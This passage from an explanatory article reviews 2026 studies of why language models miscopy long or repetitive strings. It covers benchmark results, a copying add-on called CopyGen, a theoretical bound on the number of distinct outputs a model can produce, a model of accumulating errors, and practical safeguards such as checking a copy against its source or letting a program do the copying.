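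A third test was closer to everyday work. The models received numbers from a simulated physical signal, such as a pendulum or a train of pulses, and had to write them as a Python list. Each signal repeated exactly every 2 to 10 numbers, so a list of 500 contained the same cycle at least 50 times. Real measurements should be easier to copy because they contain noise and rarely repeat so exactly. The scoring program compared only the numbers, so a misplaced space or bracket didn't count as an error.

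All five models failed on a substantial share of the inputs, although every input fit easily within their context windows. Accuracy fell as the inputs got longer, often to well below 50%. On the lists, a 350-million-parameter model with 2D-RoPE did much better than any of the five, but it had been trained on that task.

Another test varied repetition while keeping the length at 1,000 letters. Wen and colleagues repeated a random block of 4 to 10 letters to fill the string, then switched some letters at random between a and b. With blocks of 10 letters, switching 2% of the letters leaves about 82% of the blocks intact, and switching 10% leaves about 35%. GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Qwen3.6-Plus all copied less accurately when more blocks stayed intact, at every block length. This is the best evidence that repetition itself causes errors in these models, because the string length and the alphabet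 stayed the same.

Guo and colleagues tested the models on strings of random letters, runs averaging 101 letters, and a single repeated letter, with 50 trials for each length and kind of string. The models copied the random letters almost perfectly but sometimes failed badly on the other two kinds. On strings of 300 identical letters, Qwen3.5 sometimes wrote far too much, as in the 79,984-character answer mentioned earlier, sometimes stopped too early, and sometimes returned nothing.

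The overlong answer probably stopped only because of the test's 20,000-token limit. If Qwen3.5 writes b's four to a token, that answer took 19,996 tokens. Qwen3.5 also gave empty answers to 17% of the strings with long runs and 28% of the strings of one letter.

Guo and colleagues plot results for GPT-5.5 and Gemini at two levels of reasoning each, but draw no conclusion about whether more reasoning helped. In principle it could, because a model can use its reasoning to count the letters in a run, though it would still have to write the right number of letters in its answer. Most of the settings in both studies had little or no reasoning, so the results are weaker evidence about models that reason at length. The results also apply only to models available by mid-2026, and several of the companies have since released stronger ones.

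### How tokenisers change the task

A tokeniser that packs several letters into one token makes a long run shorter but just as repetitive. In the earlier example of 300 b's packed into blocks of four, the model has to stop after 75 tokens instead of 300, but the tokens are identical and so don't indicate its position in the run.

Packing several symbols into one token can make some strings easier to copy. A tokeniser that grouped zeros and ones in threes would produce eight different tokens instead of two, and having more distinct tokens makes it easier for a model to find the right place in the string by matching. Wen and colleagues avoided such packing, so their tests may be harder than copying the same pattern written as ordinary digits.

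### Copying from contracts, papers and code

*When Copying Is Hard* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested copying from longer documents. In three tests, the model had to find a contract clause, a passage in a biomedical paper or a snippet of Python code, and reproduce it exactly. A fourth used artificial login keys made of random characters. On the contracts, DeepSeek V4 Pro was exactly right 56% of the time, and the much smaller Qwen3-8B was exactly right 16% of the time. Some of these failures may not be copying errors, because the model also had to choose the right clause and put it into a structured format.

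In most copying errors, the model either replaced a token in the middle of a passage with a plausible alternative or continued past the end of the passage. Zhang and colleagues measured the gap between the scores of the next source token and its strongest competitor. In Qwen3-8B, this gap was usually large when the model copied correctly. When the model made an error in the middle of a passage, the correct token typically scored just below a competitor. When it ran past the end, the next source token often scored just above the token that should have ended the copy.

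Small corrections to the scores should therefore prevent many errors. Zhang and colleagues built an add-on called CopyGen that makes such corrections without changing the language model's weights:

1. It searches the source for the longest stretch of text that matches the end of what the model has written.
2. If the match is long enough, a small trained network decides whether to start copying and proposes how many of the following source tokens to copy.
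3. CopyGen runs the proposed tokens through the language model and adjusts the gap for each one slightly up or down.
4. It keeps the tokens up to the first one whose adjusted gap is too small.

Across three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters, CopyGen raised the average exact-match score by a relative 35% or so. With both fine-tuning and CopyGen, Qwen3-8B reached 96% on contracts. Most of that gain probably came from fine-tuning, since CopyGen raised the average score of the fine-tuned models by only about 4%. CopyGen finds its place by matching, so a long run of one letter would match in many places, and CopyGen would depend on the adjusted scores to stop correctly.

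### Fine-tuning and longer strings

Fine-tuning works less well when the test strings differ from the training strings. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on unbalanced two-symbol strings of up to about 1,000 symbols. The model still failed in their copying tests, which included strings about four times as long and strings made by repeated doubling, so both the length and the kind of string could be new to it.

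In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several pretrained models to copy random strings of length 50 or less. They stopped training each model when it copied all strings of length 50 correctly, or after 10,000 steps. Accuracy stayed near 100% on short strings, then dropped abruptly beyond a length that varied by model.

### A bound on the number of outputs

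Meyer and colleagues explain this drop with a counting argument, similar to the one for recurrent networks with a fixed-size memory. Because of rounding, a model can distinguish only a limited number of prompts of a given length. If it always picks the highest-scoring token, it produces one output for each of these prompts.

Suppose that the model represents each prompt token by d numbers between −B and B, and can't distinguish numbers that are closer together than ε. With a prompt of m tokens, it can then produce at most

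(1 + 2B/ε)^(dm)

different outputs. There are V^n strings of n tokens over a vocabulary of V tokens, so some strings must be out of reach when

n > m · d · ln(1 + 2B/ε) / ln V

Beyond this length, each extra token divides the largest possible share of reachable strings by V.

The bound is far above what copying requires. For Pythia-160M, a small language model, Meyer and colleagues give d = 768, B = 63.62 and V = 50,304, and they set ε to 1/1,024. With these values, the limit is about 836 output tokens per prompt token, while copying needs about one.

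Researchers tested the bound by freezing the model's weights and optimising up to five prompt vectors until the model wrote a chosen text. The text length at which this worked half the time grew in proportion to the number of vectors. For Pythia-160M, the theoretical limit was about nine times the measured one, and each vector could produce roughly 90 tokens of ordinary text. Ordinary prompts can't use vectors chosen this freely, but the experiment supports the prediction that a longer prompt can make a model write a longer text.

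A second bound covers prompts of any length. It assumes that a model can't distinguish two prompts if the overall distributions of their token vectors are similar enough. The number of possible outputs is then finite, so no fixed model can copy strings of unlimited length.

Meyer and colleagues connect this second bound with the abrupt drop in their fine-tuned models. The bound does predict a sharp drop, but not at these lengths. If the constants for Pythia-160M also apply here, the bound takes effect only at a length that is a number with more than 4,000 digits, far beyond any prompt a model can process. The drop more likely occurred because the models had trained on strings of at most 50 symbols, since other transformers learned to copy strings of 1,000 symbols after training at that length.

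The bound also doesn't explain why repetition is difficult. There are only 26 strings of 3,000 identical lowercase letters, so a model with very few possible outputs could still produce them all. Guo and colleagues found repetitive strings harder to copy than random ones, which is the reverse of what we would expect if the number of possible outputs were the main obstacle.

### How small errors add up

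Accuracy can also fall suddenly because small errors accumulate. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, suggest that attention gives a little weight to tokens it should ignore, which shifts the network's final vector. The right token still has the highest score unless the shift exceeds a threshold, and writing that token removes the error. Past the threshold, the model writes a wrong token.

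They assume that the largest shift during an output has q independent components, each normally distributed with mean 0 and a standard deviation proportional to the length c. If the errors from different tokens were independent, the standard deviation would grow only with the square root of c. It can grow faster when the tokens come from a small set, such as digits, because the same small fault in the weights then affects many tokens similarly.

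The model gives an exact output if the largest shift stays below the threshold. With q = 2, the probability of this is

1 − exp(−1/(rc²))

where r measures how noisy the attention is compared with the threshold. The table compares this formula with independent errors, for a model that gets 99% of outputs exactly right at length 100.

| Length | Independent errors | Accumulating errors |
|---|---|---|
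| 50 | 99.5% | over 99.9% |
| 100 | 99% | 99% |
| 200 | 98% | 68% |
| 400 | 96% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 4.5% |

Because errors accumulate with length, a model that copies almost perfectly at length 50 can fail on most strings of length 400 while following the same procedure. A sharp drop in accuracy therefore doesn't prove that the model has switched methods or reached a fixed limit.

Raju and Netrapalli tested the general formula on three models from 2025 (Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1), using eight tasks and about 200,000 prompts. Accuracy fell with length even though all three models reasoned before answering. The formula fitted all three well on list reversal, the task closest to copying, except that it overestimated Flash's accuracy on short lists. A formula that assumes independent errors did not fit the data well.

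The formula failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition. It worked once the prompt specified the exact steps to follow, which suggests that the model had been using different methods for numbers of different lengths.

*A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025) also compared accuracy with the level predicted if errors were independent. On repetitive tasks, accuracy fell faster than predicted in all 19 combinations of model and task.

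These results support the shape of the curve more than the proposed cause. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention errors inside the models, and a version of the formula whose shift grows with the square root of c fitted about as well. The formula also contains no measure of repetition, so r or q would have to differ between random letters and long runs.

One test is consistent with their explanation. Raju and Netrapalli asked Flash to rewrite numbers as polynomials before multiplying them, so that 42 became 4x + 2 and each digit had a label for its place. With this prompt, Flash multiplied more accurately than Pro did with an ordinary prompt. The labels work similarly to the index hints described earlier.

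### When errors matter, and copying with a program

Some software catches copying errors before they do damage. When a language model edits code through Aider, a coding assistant, it has to quote the lines it is replacing exactly as they appear in the file, including spaces and comments. *Benchmarking Correctness and Security in Multi-Turn Code Generation* (2025) records a case in which the quotation didn't match and Aider stopped at its limit of three retries. A miscopied number in a data table is more dangerous, because the table may still look normal and the program that reads it may run without reporting an error.

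The 2026 tests suggest that repetitive material needs the most care. Many passwords and access keys look like random letters, which the leading models copied almost perfectly. Configuration values with long runs of zeros, tables with many identical rows and regularly repeating sensor readings are more like the strings that caused errors. When the source is available, a program can compare the copy with it and reject the copy if they differ.

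A program can also do the copying. If the text is already in a file, the model only has to write a command that names the file, and the computer copies the contents exactly, however long or repetitive they are. Raju and Netrapalli point out that language models can easily write code for simple tasks like the ones in their paper.

Using a program to copy the text doesn't help if the text is only in the prompt and the model has to type it into the program, since that is the same copying task. The model could avoid typing 300 b's by writing a command that repeats b 300 times, but it would first have to count them correctly.

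Some AI agents already avoid copying long texts. According to *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (2026), the software that runs them now saves long tool results to files and gives the model a pointer or a short preview. This saves tokens but can make the agent less accurate. In the study's main experiment, agents used a chemistry simulator that produced reports of up to 846,800 characters. Some received the full report, while others received a table of contents and chose which lines to read. The two groups computed the correct value about equally often, but agents with the table of contents were less likely to give it as their answer.
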